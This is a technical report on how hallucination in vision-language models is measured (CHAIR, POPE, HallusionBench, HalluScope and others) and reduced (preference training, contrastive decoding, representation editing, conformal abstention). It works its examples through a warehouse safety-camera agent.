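Mickus and colleagues also count a claim as a hallucination if it cannot be confirmed from the picture, so "the driver was in a hurry" would count even if it were true. Hedged wording such as "it looks like" does not count, and neither do omissions. An agent that overlooks a person and files nothing has therefore missed a hazard without hallucinating. If it instead writes "the aisle is clear", it has made a false statement, which does count. An agent can have a low hallucination rate and a high miss rate, so a site has to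 measure both.

The cause of a false statement also matters. A better camera might help if the worker is too small or blurred for the model to make out. It would do little if the model has enough visual detail but answers based on what usually appears in such scenes.

### CHAIR and the length of a report

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR. They used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had outlined 80 kinds of object. Software picks out the objects that a caption mentions, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks whether each object appears among the outlines or in captions that people wrote for the same photograph. There are two scores:

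CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose one report mentions a forklift, a worker, a pallet and a ladder, but there was no ladder. A second report correctly mentions a forklift and a worker. CHAIRi is 1/6, or 17 per cent, and CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50 per cent.

CHAIRs tends to rise with the length of the text. If each mention has an independent 5 per cent chance of being invented, a report with 3 mentions has a 14 per cent chance of containing an invention, and one with 15 has a 54 per cent chance. CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early VLM, first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRi rose from 10.5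 to 18.8 per cent.

Researchers still use CHAIR; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A model can get a perfect CHAIR score by writing almost nothing, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

The list of objects is a bigger problem for a warehouse, because MSCOCO's 80 categories include people and trucks but no forklifts, pallets or safety helmets. An agent could mention a nonexistent forklift in every report without affecting its score, unless the tester wrote a new list and labelled pictures from the site.

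### POPE and the model that says "yes" too often

Li and colleagues avoided the problems of free description by asking yes-or-no questions. Their test, POPE, takes 500 MSCOCO photographs and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. There are three versions of the test, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

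- **Random:** any object that is not in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in this picture. If the picture shows a dining table with no chairs, the question might be about a chair.

The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms:

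F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published the full counts for 17 models. Two of them, on the adversarial version, show how little F1 can reveal about false "yes" answers:

| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma-3B | A model that always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present objects confirmed, of 1,500 | 1,439 | 1,160 | 1,500 |
| Absent objects confirmed, of 1,500 | 506 | 78 | 1,500 |
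| Precision | 0.740 | 0.937 | 0.500 |
| Recall | 0.959 | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.667 |

InternVL answered "yes" 1,945 times and was right 1,439 times, which gives a precision of 0.740. It answered "yes" for a third of the objects that were absent, while PaliGemma did so for one in 19, yet their F1 scores are almost the same. InternVL's high recall offsets its false "yes" answers, and F1 does not directly count correct "no" answers.

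The test also has equal numbers of present and absent objects, which keeps precision high. Suppose the two models kept their error rates from the test in the earlier warehouse, with 20 hazards among 10,000 clips a day. InternVL would find 19 hazards and raise about 3,370 false alarms, and PaliGemma would find 15 and raise about 520. Their F1 scores would drop to 0.01 and 0.06.

Even the score for always saying "yes" depends on the mix of questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a similar test on another photograph collection. The second test has three questions about absent objects for each question about a present one, so a model that always says "yes" would get an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.67 on POPE. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of absent objects that a model says are present, as well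 as its recall.

### Wrong labels in the tests

Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck every POPE label. Of the labels that said an object was present, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Labels that said an object was absent were more accurate, with 1.7 per cent wrong and 4.3 per cent ambiguous.

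These errors are large compared with the differences between models. On the original labels, the top four models had average F1 scores between 89.7 and 90.1 per cent. After the correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. On the random version, most models were now found to have answered "yes" for nearly twice as many absent objects, because many of the "yes" answers originally scored as correct had matched a wrong label.

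Some of the wrong "absent" labels were for people in the background or behind glass. A model that correctly reported one of these people lost marks for hallucinating. The same could easily happen in a warehouse test if annotators work quickly through wide-angle footage, and the best model would then lose the most marks.

The labelling method also changes the score. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from image-segmentation software, MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the adversarial version fell from 71.4 to 62.7 per cent. They attribute the change to the software's finer distinctions between objects.

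Even with corrected labels, the test is too easy for current models. Many of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested answered more than 90 per cent of both kinds of question correctly. *DASH* (2025) proposes a harder test using pictures that had misled several models into reporting an absent object. Two people checked that the object was absent.

### Changing the picture but not the question

A model can answer some questions correctly without using the picture, much as models completed some of AsgardBench's household tasks without pictures. One way to detect this is to change the picture so that the correct answer changes, then ask the same question again.

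Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, did this with 165 original and 181 edited images, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions. Their strictest score gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of the image:

question-pair accuracy = questions answered correctly for every version / all questions

To test a safety camera's model, an evaluator could ask "Is the worker wearing a helmet?" about a real frame and a copy with the helmet edited out. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the answers right but scores zero on question-pair accuracy, which requires both answers in a pair to be correct.

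GPT-4V, the best model of 2023, answered 67.6 per cent of individual questions correctly but only 31.4 per cent of question pairs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.5 per cent on pairs, below the 15.6 per cent for random guessing. These scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

Guan and colleagues also asked some questions without an image to see what a model would answer from memory. In one case, GPT-4V correctly named the state that was farthest north. After an editor swapped Delaware and Arizona on the map, it gave the same answer. Guan and colleagues call this a "language hallucination" and call a misreading of the image a "visual illusion". They attributed 22 per cent of GPT-4V's failures to language and 46 per cent to vision, and could not clearly assign the rest.

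A current version of this approach comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*. They used image generators to make 300 pairs of pictures, each with one normal scene and one that defies common sense, such as a hand with six fingers or a whale in a fish tank. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly for the normal pictures and 60 per cent for the strange ones (the figures are illustrative). Chen and colleagues would calculate:

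- **Accuracy drop:** 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.
- **Relative drop:** 30 / 90, or one-third of the model's normal accuracy.
- **Collapse rate:** the share of wrong answers about strange pictures that give the normal answer, such as five fingers. If 100 of the 120 wrong answers do so, the rate is 83 per cent. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would have a rate of about 33 per cent.

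One study of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that even strong models often gave the normal answer when the picture showed something else. This matters for safety monitoring because many hazards are departures from the normal scene. A model that counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand might also report a helmet on a bareheaded worker because everyone else at the site wears one.

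A high collapse rate does not prove that the model could see the anomaly. Someone who can't count the fingers in a blurred picture would also guess five. The model is more likely to have seen the anomaly in CDH-Bench, where people checked that each one was clear and central, than in footage where a helmet is 12 pixels wide. On site footage, a tester could enlarge the relevant part of the frame and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, the model probably couldn't make out the detail before.

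### Questions that assume something false

A manager might tell the camera agent to "describe how the forklift endangered the worker". The instruction assumes there is a worker, and models often accept such assumptions even when the picture contradicts them.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) introduces HalluScope, a test for hallucination in vision-language models. It has two sets of 3,000 MSCOCO images, with four questions about each image. For a baseball scene, three of the questions are whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth is what logo is on the batter's cap, and a correct answer points out that there is no cap.

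To find a plausible absent object, they calculate how often each pair of objects appears together compared with chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of images that contain both objects. For every candidate, the software adds up its PMI with each object in the picture, and it selects the highest-scoring candidate that is absent. In the set that uses MSCOCO's object labels, the models answered these percentages of the questions correctly:

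| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Question that assumes the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

InternVL correctly rejected a plausible but absent object in 65 per cent of cases when the question was neutral, but in only 42 per cent when the question assumed the object was there. Leading questions can therefore cause hallucinations that neutral questions would not.

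Khayatan and colleagues also conclude that the models' visual perception is mostly good enough, because the models do well on the first two kinds of question. This is less certain, because someone who knew only that the picture showed a baseball game would guess that there was a bat, no statue and a cap, and would get the same pattern of right and wrong answers. The models may recognise the scene without making out every object in it. All five models are small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

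Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested larger models with a harder trap, an absent object that looks like something in the picture. One photograph shows a newspaper, and the question is where the magazine is. They used 258 photographs with four questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

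| Model | Present object | Look-alike, neutral question | Unrelated absent object, assumed present | Look-alike, assumed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8 | 79.8 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning | 100.0 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 68.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning | 96.1 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.3 |

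Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without reasoning. All five were worse at rejecting the look-alike when they reasoned, with average accuracy falling from 60.9 to 40.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model uses the extra text to turn weak visual cues into support for the false assumption. However, models that wrote out their reasoning were slightly more accurate at applying the mine's safety rules, so a site should test the setting it will use rather than always turn reasoning off.

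Qwen3.5-Plus also chose the look-alike pairs, which may have helped it get the best score. People might also disagree about some pairs, such as whether a folded paper is a newspaper or a magazine. But the neutral and loaded questions use the same pictures and pairs, so unclear pictures alone cannot explain the large drop in score between the two.

A tester should give the camera agent the exact instruction planned for deployment and run it on clips where the instruction's assumptions are false. The clips could show a forklift with nobody nearby, or a worker next to a pallet truck that resembles a forklift.

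### Orders that do not match the scene

A robot can make the same mistake when it moves or grips something. Suppose someone orders the truck to collect the blue drum from bay 4, but the bay contains only a blue bin. The truck should report that the drum is missing or ask for clarification. If the VLA treats the bin as the drum, it may deliver the wrong goods or lift a load whose weight it has misjudged.

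Wang and colleagues mention embodied agents as one reason to care about hallucination, but they tested only text answers about still photographs. A model that writes "there is no drum" might still send the robot to the bin when it has to choose a movement, so a test for the truck has to record what the robot does.

A tester can give the robot the same order twice, once with the requested drum in the bay and once with only a bin there. The robot needs separate scores for valid and impossible orders, because a robot that refused every order would score perfectly on the impossible ones. Suppose it rejects 70 per cent of impossible orders and accepts 95 per cent of valid ones. If 5 of 1,000 daily orders are impossible because the stock records are wrong, it will act on one or two of them and refuse about 50 valid orders. Staff might then start to override its refusals without checking the bay.

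The tester should also vary what is wrong with the order. The order may refer to an object that is missing, in another place or a different colour, or it may assume an event that has not happened, such as "follow the forklift once it has unloaded". Stopping to ask is usually safe in an empty bay, but a truck that stops on a crossing may block it while waiting for an answer, so the test should record where the truck stops.

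### Finding errors in written reports

Yes-or-no questions do not measure how often an agent invents details in a full report. Someone has to read the report and mark the unsupported parts, and readers often disagree about where these begin and end. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing. All three annotators found an invention, but one marked four passages, another two, and the third the whole answer. The share of reports with at least one hallucination is therefore a safer measure than the number of hallucinations per report, which in this case could be four, two or one.

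The SHEEP dataset contains 18,400 answers from five VLMs and 1,600 answers with deliberate errors. People wrote 400 of the answers with deliberate errors, and software translated those to produce the other 1,200, which people then corrected. The dataset's answers are in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Deliberate errors let testers include enough examples of rare kinds, such as misread text. They also do not depend on the errors typical of one model, which may be out of date by the time a benchmark appears.

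Mickus and colleagues tested whether human-written errors could substitute for real ones. They used ten VLMs as judges in four languages. The judges' scores on the human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.92. This supports using human-written errors to compare judges, but it does not show that a judge will find the same share of errors in real reports.

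The results are discouraging for replacing the safety manager with a second model. Gemma 3 27B received the image, question and answer, and had to identify the type of hallucination, if any. It matched at least one of the three annotators on 66 per cent of the human-written answers, but on only 46 to 57 per cent of the answers from the five VLMs. Ordinary incident reports may be easier to check, because the test used unusual material, such as images of three-legged cats and questions with false assumptions.

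A site can use the same idea to test its own checker, whether a person or a model. Someone takes 100 correct reports, plants one error in each of 50, such as changing "bay 18" to "bay 13", and counts how many errors the checker finds and how many correct reports it rejects.

### From everyday photographs to site cameras

CHAIR, POPE, HalluScope and PVFH-Bench all use MSCOCO photographs, in which the photographer usually chose the subject. A fixed site camera covers a wide area, and the important person may be at its edge. If a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 90 degrees, its view at 30 metres is 60 metres wide, and a person half a metre wide covers 16 pixels. Halving the frame's width to save computing time leaves 8 pixels. Many vision encoders divide the picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so the person would be narrower than one patch.

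Some old, indirect evidence suggests that hallucination increases in unfamiliar scenes. Rohrbach and colleagues tested four captioning models on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. In one model, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent, and in another from 15.4 to 21.3 per cent. A third also got worse. The fourth improved, but its object detector had seen the test images during training. The test used new combinations of everyday objects in ordinary photographs, so switching to images from a site camera could have a much larger effect.

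The LogiScope-VQA results, which include many false alarms and weak scores on fine detail, are more direct evidence about errors on such cameras. But they do not show whether a model's POPE score would have predicted its errors. Testing that would require running the same models on both kinds of picture and comparing their rankings, as Mickus and colleagues did for their judges.

A good POPE score is weak evidence that a model will be reliable in a particular warehouse. A low score is more useful, because a model that reports chairs that aren't there in clear photographs is unlikely to become reliable when the images are worse. Site cameras may also make the model rely more on what it expects to see, since their images have less detail to contradict a plausible guess.

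A site can build its own version of these tests from recorded frames at the resolution the agent will receive. For each camera, the tester shows the agent frames with and without a person near the forklift, asks whether a person is there, and repeats the question with a blank image. If the agent often answers "yes" to the blank image, it is guessing from the question. Two people should check each frame's label against the full-resolution recording, where they are more likely to see someone standing behind glass.

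## Reducing hallucination and what it costs

Developers can reduce hallucination by retraining a VLM, changing how it selects words, or checking its answers before anyone relies on them. Most of these methods lower the hallucination rate on at least one test. Several also make the model mention less of what is actually in the picture, which can lead to more missed hazards at a work site.

### Why models invent things

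Learned word associations are the best-known cause of hallucination. A VLM learns from huge amounts of text which words occur together, so "forklift" makes "driver" more probable whatever the picture shows. According to *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Tian and Xie, 2026), a model usually bases its answer mostly on the visual evidence when that evidence is clear, but falls back on what is statistically plausible when it is weak. The earlier tests with the altered map and the six-fingered hand fit this account.

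Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, looked for signs of hallucination inside two recent models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, as the models described MSCOCO photographs. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Attention was more scattered shortly before the models mentioned an invented object than before a real one. The models also drew less on the prompt and on their own earlier words, so they had not simply switched from the picture to the text. A small classifier using these measurements caught 86 per cent of the passages leading up to an invented object in Qwen3-VL-8B, with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent.

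Weak visual detail is another cause. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, disturbed pictures by adding noise or hiding parts of them. The stronger the disturbance, the more LLaVA-1.6's internal description of a picture varied and the more the model hallucinated. To test whether this instability was a cause, they trained the model to describe disturbed copies of a picture similarly and to keep its text close to correct captions. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 48.6 to 35.4 per cent. Training only the visual part also reduced hallucination on two tests, which is fairly good evidence that unstable visual detail contributes.

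Training can also reward guessing. Suppose a marking scheme gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while refusing scores zero, so the model does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing is better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. FieldWorkArena has no such penalty, so its marking favours guessing.

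Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SARGO* that rewards matter in this way. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for mentioning real objects and a penalty for inventing them. Without the penalty, the model found 79.9 per cent of the real objects instead of 75.9, but the share of its mentioned objects that were invented rose from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent, almost exactly the rate before this training. The experiment does not show how much of the hallucination in commercial models comes from their original training.

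### Training on preferred and rejected answers

For this remedy, developers collect pairs of answers about the same picture, one accurate and one with an invention. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*w*) / π₀(*w*) ) − log( π(*l*) / π₀(*l*) ) ] ).

Here *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for whether the model mentions everything it can see.

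In the table of AMBER results, coverage is the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention. Sarker and colleagues ran the LLaVA tests, and Li and colleagues ran the Qwen tests, so only rows with the same model are comparable.

| Model and training | Invented share of objects mentioned (%) | Descriptions with an invention (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, untreated | 8.3 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
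| with DPO | 6.3 | 41.4 | 57.1 |
| with CHiP | 3.9 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| with INFUSE | 3.1 | 24.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untreated | 8.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| with OPA-DPO | 5.9 | 38.5 | 66.6 |
| with SARGO | 3.9 | 36.7 | 76.2 |
| with SARGO, no penalty for short or repetitive answers | 1.7 | 6.8 | 58.0 |

The three preference methods, DPO and its variants CHiP and OPA-DPO, all reduced both inventions and coverage. DPO also raised the untreated model's hallucination rate from 42.7 to 46.2 per cent on MMHal-Bench, a set of questions about images with GPT-4 as judge. CHiP lowered the F1 score for relations between objects on AMBER from 69.6 to 62.0. That decline could matter more than a few invented objects for an agent that has to tell whether a worker is beside a forklift or under its forks.

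INFUSE, from Sarker and colleagues, follows the stabilising described above with a second stage, in which the model learns to match each picture to its own caption. SARGO has the model write eight answers per picture and scores each for invented details, coverage and length. It then compares how probable each word is with and without a list of what the picture contains. Words the list supports get more of the reward for a good answer and less of the penalty for a bad one, so the model does not unlearn a correct detail because it appeared next to a false one.

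Both methods increased coverage and reduced invented claims, and neither hurt the general abilities their developers tested. The loss of detail is therefore avoidable. But the model with by far the lowest hallucination rate, in the last row of the table, had learned to give extremely short answers.

Site managers would also have to supply training data. SARGO learns from annotated photographs of everyday objects, so someone would have to annotate frames from the site to teach it about forklifts and pallet trucks.

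### Contrasting the real picture with a degraded one

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), published in 2024, leaves the model's training alone. The software runs the model twice for every word, once with the real picture *v* and once with a noisy copy *v*′. Words that remain just as likely when the picture is ruined probably come from language habits, so the software marks them down:

*p*(*y*) = softmax[ (1 + α) logit(*y* | *v*, *x*) − α logit(*y* | *v*′, *x*) ].

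A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word *y*, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *x* is the prompt and the text so far, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the camera agent has written "Next to the forklift is a" and the choice is between "worker" and "pallet". The picture shows a pallet. With α = 1 and invented scores:

| Word | Score with the real picture | Score with the noisy picture | Corrected score |
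|---|---|---|---|
| worker | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| pallet | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

Before the correction, "worker" has a probability of 55 per cent. Afterwards it has 17 per cent, and the agent will probably write "pallet".

The same subtraction can remove a real worker from the model's output, because VCD penalises words that don't depend on the picture, even when they are true. If the worker is so small and blurred that the noise makes no difference, "worker" might score 2.0 with and without the noise. Its corrected score is then 2.0, still below 3.1, and its probability drops to 25 per cent.

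Huang warns in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) that the correction can also favor unlikely words. If "giraffe" scores −3 with the real picture and −12 with the noisy one, its corrected score is 6, higher than that of either sensible word. Designers therefore let the correction choose only among words that are already reasonably probable with the real picture.

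### When to intervene

Hu and colleagues tested VCD on the two recent models and found that applying it to every word often did harm. They then used their attention classifier to switch VCD on only when a hallucination seemed likely. The table shows hallucination rates in per cent. The untreated models used ordinary random sampling of words.

| Test and model | Untreated | VCD on every word | VCD only at risky points |
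|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| AMBER, InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3 | 38.7 | 28.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.4 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| MMHal-Bench, InternVL3.5-8B | 37.9 | 44.8 | 36.8 |

The selective version was better in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth. But with two of the four other contrastive methods tested, it raised Qwen's hallucination rate on AMBER by about 3 percentage points.

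The classifier still switched the correction on for about 70 per cent of words, so the group tested whether the benefit came merely from correcting less. They applied corrections to a random 70 per cent of words on 100 photographs and averaged the results over five contrastive methods. The share of captions with an invention was 36.9 per cent with random correction, 36.4 per cent with constant correction and 32.4 per cent with the classifier, so the timing of corrections matters. In most settings the classifier also rescued around 60 per cent of the answers that constant correction had made worse, but it spoiled some that constant correction had improved.

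### Editing the model's internal representations

A VLM represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, *h*. Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, change these numbers while the model is writing. Their system, HIRE, first learns how *h* differs when the same text accompanies an intact picture and a noisy one. In use, a small network called a router decides which tokens are risky, and for those tokens the software replaces *h* with

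*h* + αΔ,

where Δ points from the "noisy picture" state towards the "intact picture" state.

On LLaVA-1.5, HIRE reduced the share of captions containing a hallucination from 51.3 to 30.2 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for VCD. HIRE needed about 15 per cent more computation than the untreated model, while VCD needed twice as much as the untreated model. With HIRE, coverage on AMBER rose from 44.5 to 49.9 per cent, and scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed (1,751.6 to 1,752.0 on one, 64.3 to 63.8 on the other).

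These are some of the best results for a method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged, but the two main test models date from 2023. Suo and colleagues also trained HIRE on MSCOCO photographs and ran the caption test on other photographs from the same collection. Footage from a warehouse ceiling camera might shift *h* in a different direction, and Δ would then be wrong.

Setting the strength α to a negative value makes the model hallucinate more, which Suo and colleagues offer as a feature for creative writing. In a safety agent, changing that one number in a settings file can make hallucination worse instead of reducing it.

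### Checking a draft against the picture

An agent can also write its report and then check it. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) use the same model for both steps. Their software calculates an uncertainty score from four signals: how widely the probability is spread over possible words, how scattered the model's attention is, how much repeated answers differ, and how often the text hedges. If the score exceeds 0.3, the software finds parts of the image that received little attention, enlarges them by up to two times, and prompts the model with a narrow question, such as whether a certain object is visible. It then removes, corrects or qualifies the claim and repeats the process until the score settles.

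With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell by 9.8 percentage points, and accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE rose by 4.7 points. In one example, the model's count of cars in a car park went from 12 to 21 after it looked at enlarged sections. Enlargement is a sensible remedy when distant workers cover only a few pixels. It cannot help with a confident mistake, because no sections are enlarged when the uncertainty score is low. The method has been tested on only one model. Each enlarged section also requires another run of the model, which adds up over 10,000 clips a day.

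A separate object detector can supply information that the VLM lacks. Woodpecker, an earlier system, uses one to check claims, and Sanogo and Ardiccioni say it performs strongly but requires running several specialised models. In a warehouse, the detector and the VLM would probably still share a camera. If a rack hides most of a worker, the VLM might correctly report the person while the detector finds nobody, and the check would then delete a true report.

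Rewriting an answer to remove unsupported claims can also change its meaning. Huang compares two programs that revised written answers using the same retrieved documents. One raised the score for supported claims by 12.9 points but preserved the original meaning in only 16 per cent of cases. The other raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90 per cent. A checker could similarly change "a forklift almost hit a worker" to "a forklift is in the aisle", which the picture supports but which is no use to the safety manager because it leaves out the near miss.

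### Limiting the share of false claims

Liu and colleagues use a statistical method to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. The warehouse agent's false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, but its false discovery rate is about 97 per cent.

Their system, CORAL, works while the model answers and needs no retraining. It adds a random pattern of noise to the picture to make one copy, and subtracts the same pattern to make another. For each word it measures how far the logit drops from the original picture to each copy, giving Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, and calculates

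*M* = |Δ⁺ + Δ⁻| − |Δ⁺ − Δ⁻|.

If "forklift" drops by 1.2 in one copy and 1.0 in the other, *M* is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. Both copies weaken it, so the word seems to depend on the picture. If "ladder" drops by 0.6 in one copy and rises by 0.5 in the other, *M* is 0.1 − 1.1 = −1.0, which looks like noise.

The method assumes that unsupported words get positive and negative values of *M* equally often, so it uses the number of words at or below −*s* to estimate how many unsupported words lie at or above *s*. If 2 words lie at or below −1 and 20 lie at or above 1, the estimated false discovery rate at *s* = 1 is 2/20, or 10 per cent. CORAL picks the lowest *s* that keeps the estimated rate within the chosen limit.

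Liu and colleagues set the limit at 10 per cent and tested three models. On the adversarial version of POPE, the models' average rate fell from 9.7 to 7.6 per cent, and the share of real objects they confirmed rose from 53 to 87 per cent. But the untreated models were already under the limit, so the experiment doesn't show that CORAL can enforce it on a model that starts above it. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Untreated LLaVA-OneVision supposedly confirmed 51 per cent of the real objects. That would cap its F1 score at 68 per cent even if it never gave a false "yes", but the reported score is 81 per cent.

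Liu and colleagues say the symmetry is a working assumption, which random noise does not guarantee for these models. The estimate is crude when a picture has few claims. With three candidates, for example, it can only be zero or at least 50 per cent. The method also needs the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Abstention with a statistical guarantee

An agent that is unsure can abstain and hand the clip to a person. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the cut-off so that a stated error rate holds on average, however good or bad the model is. For the camera agent, it could work like this:

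1. People collect 99 clips that show real hazards. These are the calibration clips.
2. The agent gives each one a probability that it shows a hazard.
3. The software sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
4. In use, the agent dismisses a clip only if its probability is below the cut-off. It reports the clip or hands it to a person otherwise.

The agent will then dismiss a new hazard at most 10 per cent of the time. This is because a new hazard that resembles the 99 old ones is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the last 10 are below the cut-off. For a limit of 1 per cent, the cut-off would be the lowest of the 99 probabilities, and with fewer than 99 calibration clips, no cut-off would guarantee that limit.

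A second cut-off, set the same way from harmless clips, can determine which clips the agent reports directly. Clips between the two cut-offs go to a person.

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A warehouse can break that assumption by changing its lighting, buying a different type of forklift or moving a camera. Collecting the calibration clips from the agent's own reports also breaks it, because the hazards the agent missed would be absent. With 20 hazards a day, people would have to look through about 50,000 clips to find 99.

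Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all hazards. Suppose nine in ten hazards happen by day, and the agent dismisses 5 per cent of those but half of the ones at night. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 per cent, which is within the limit even though the night shift is far less protected than the day shift.

A poor model can also meet the limit by passing nearly every case to a person. Huang therefore separates three quantities. Coverage *C* is the share of cases that the agent answers, *R*sel is the error rate among its answers, and *R*joint = *C* × *R*sel is the error rate among all cases. An agent that answers 95 per cent of clips with 1 per cent errors has a joint rate of 0.95 per cent. One that answers half with 1.5 per cent errors has a joint rate of 0.75 per cent, which looks better even though the agent is wrong more often when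 it answers and leaves 5,000 clips a day for people.

Huang also describes a conformal method for written answers. The software splits a draft into claims, scores them, and deletes the least reliable until the rest meet the limit. For example, it might delete the bay number from an incident report that still describes the near miss. As with clips, the guarantee applies on average and depends on the reference judgement of which claims the evidence supports.

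### What carries over from one model to another

Huang's review covers 116 works, of which 21 are mainly about vision and language. It gives no average effect, because the studies differ too much in their tasks, model versions and definitions of success.

VCD shows why an average would mislead. It reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's captions and improved the POPE scores of all three models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it increased the hallucination rate of two newer models on AMBER, so a vendor could truthfully cite either the improvements or the increase.

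Some lessons about measurement carry over. A method can score better by making a model say more or less, so testers have to compare versions at similar coverage. In one test of a text model, a contrastive method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent simply because the model answered more often. The share that were true fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent.

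Huang also recommends counting the errors a remedy corrects separately from the correct answers it spoils. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 clips right. One remedy corrects 60 errors and spoils 20 correct answers, and another corrects 45 and spoils 5. Both raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the first spoils four times as many correct answers. If some of those answers had reported hazards, the site may be worse off.

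### Fewer false alarms and one more missed hazard

Suppose the warehouse adds a second check to its camera agent, and only clips that pass both count as alarms. The false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent and recall falls from 0.90 to 0.85. With 20 hazards among 10,000 clips a day:

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 18 | 17 |
| Hazards missed | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 499 | 100 |
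| Share of reports that are real | 3.5% | 15% |
| Time to read all reports, at two minutes each | 17.2 hours | 3.9 hours |

The second check cannot raise recall, because it can remove existing alarms, including real ones, but cannot add missed ones. It still leaves recall higher than the stricter setting considered earlier, which had a recall of only 0.80 at the same false-alarm rate.

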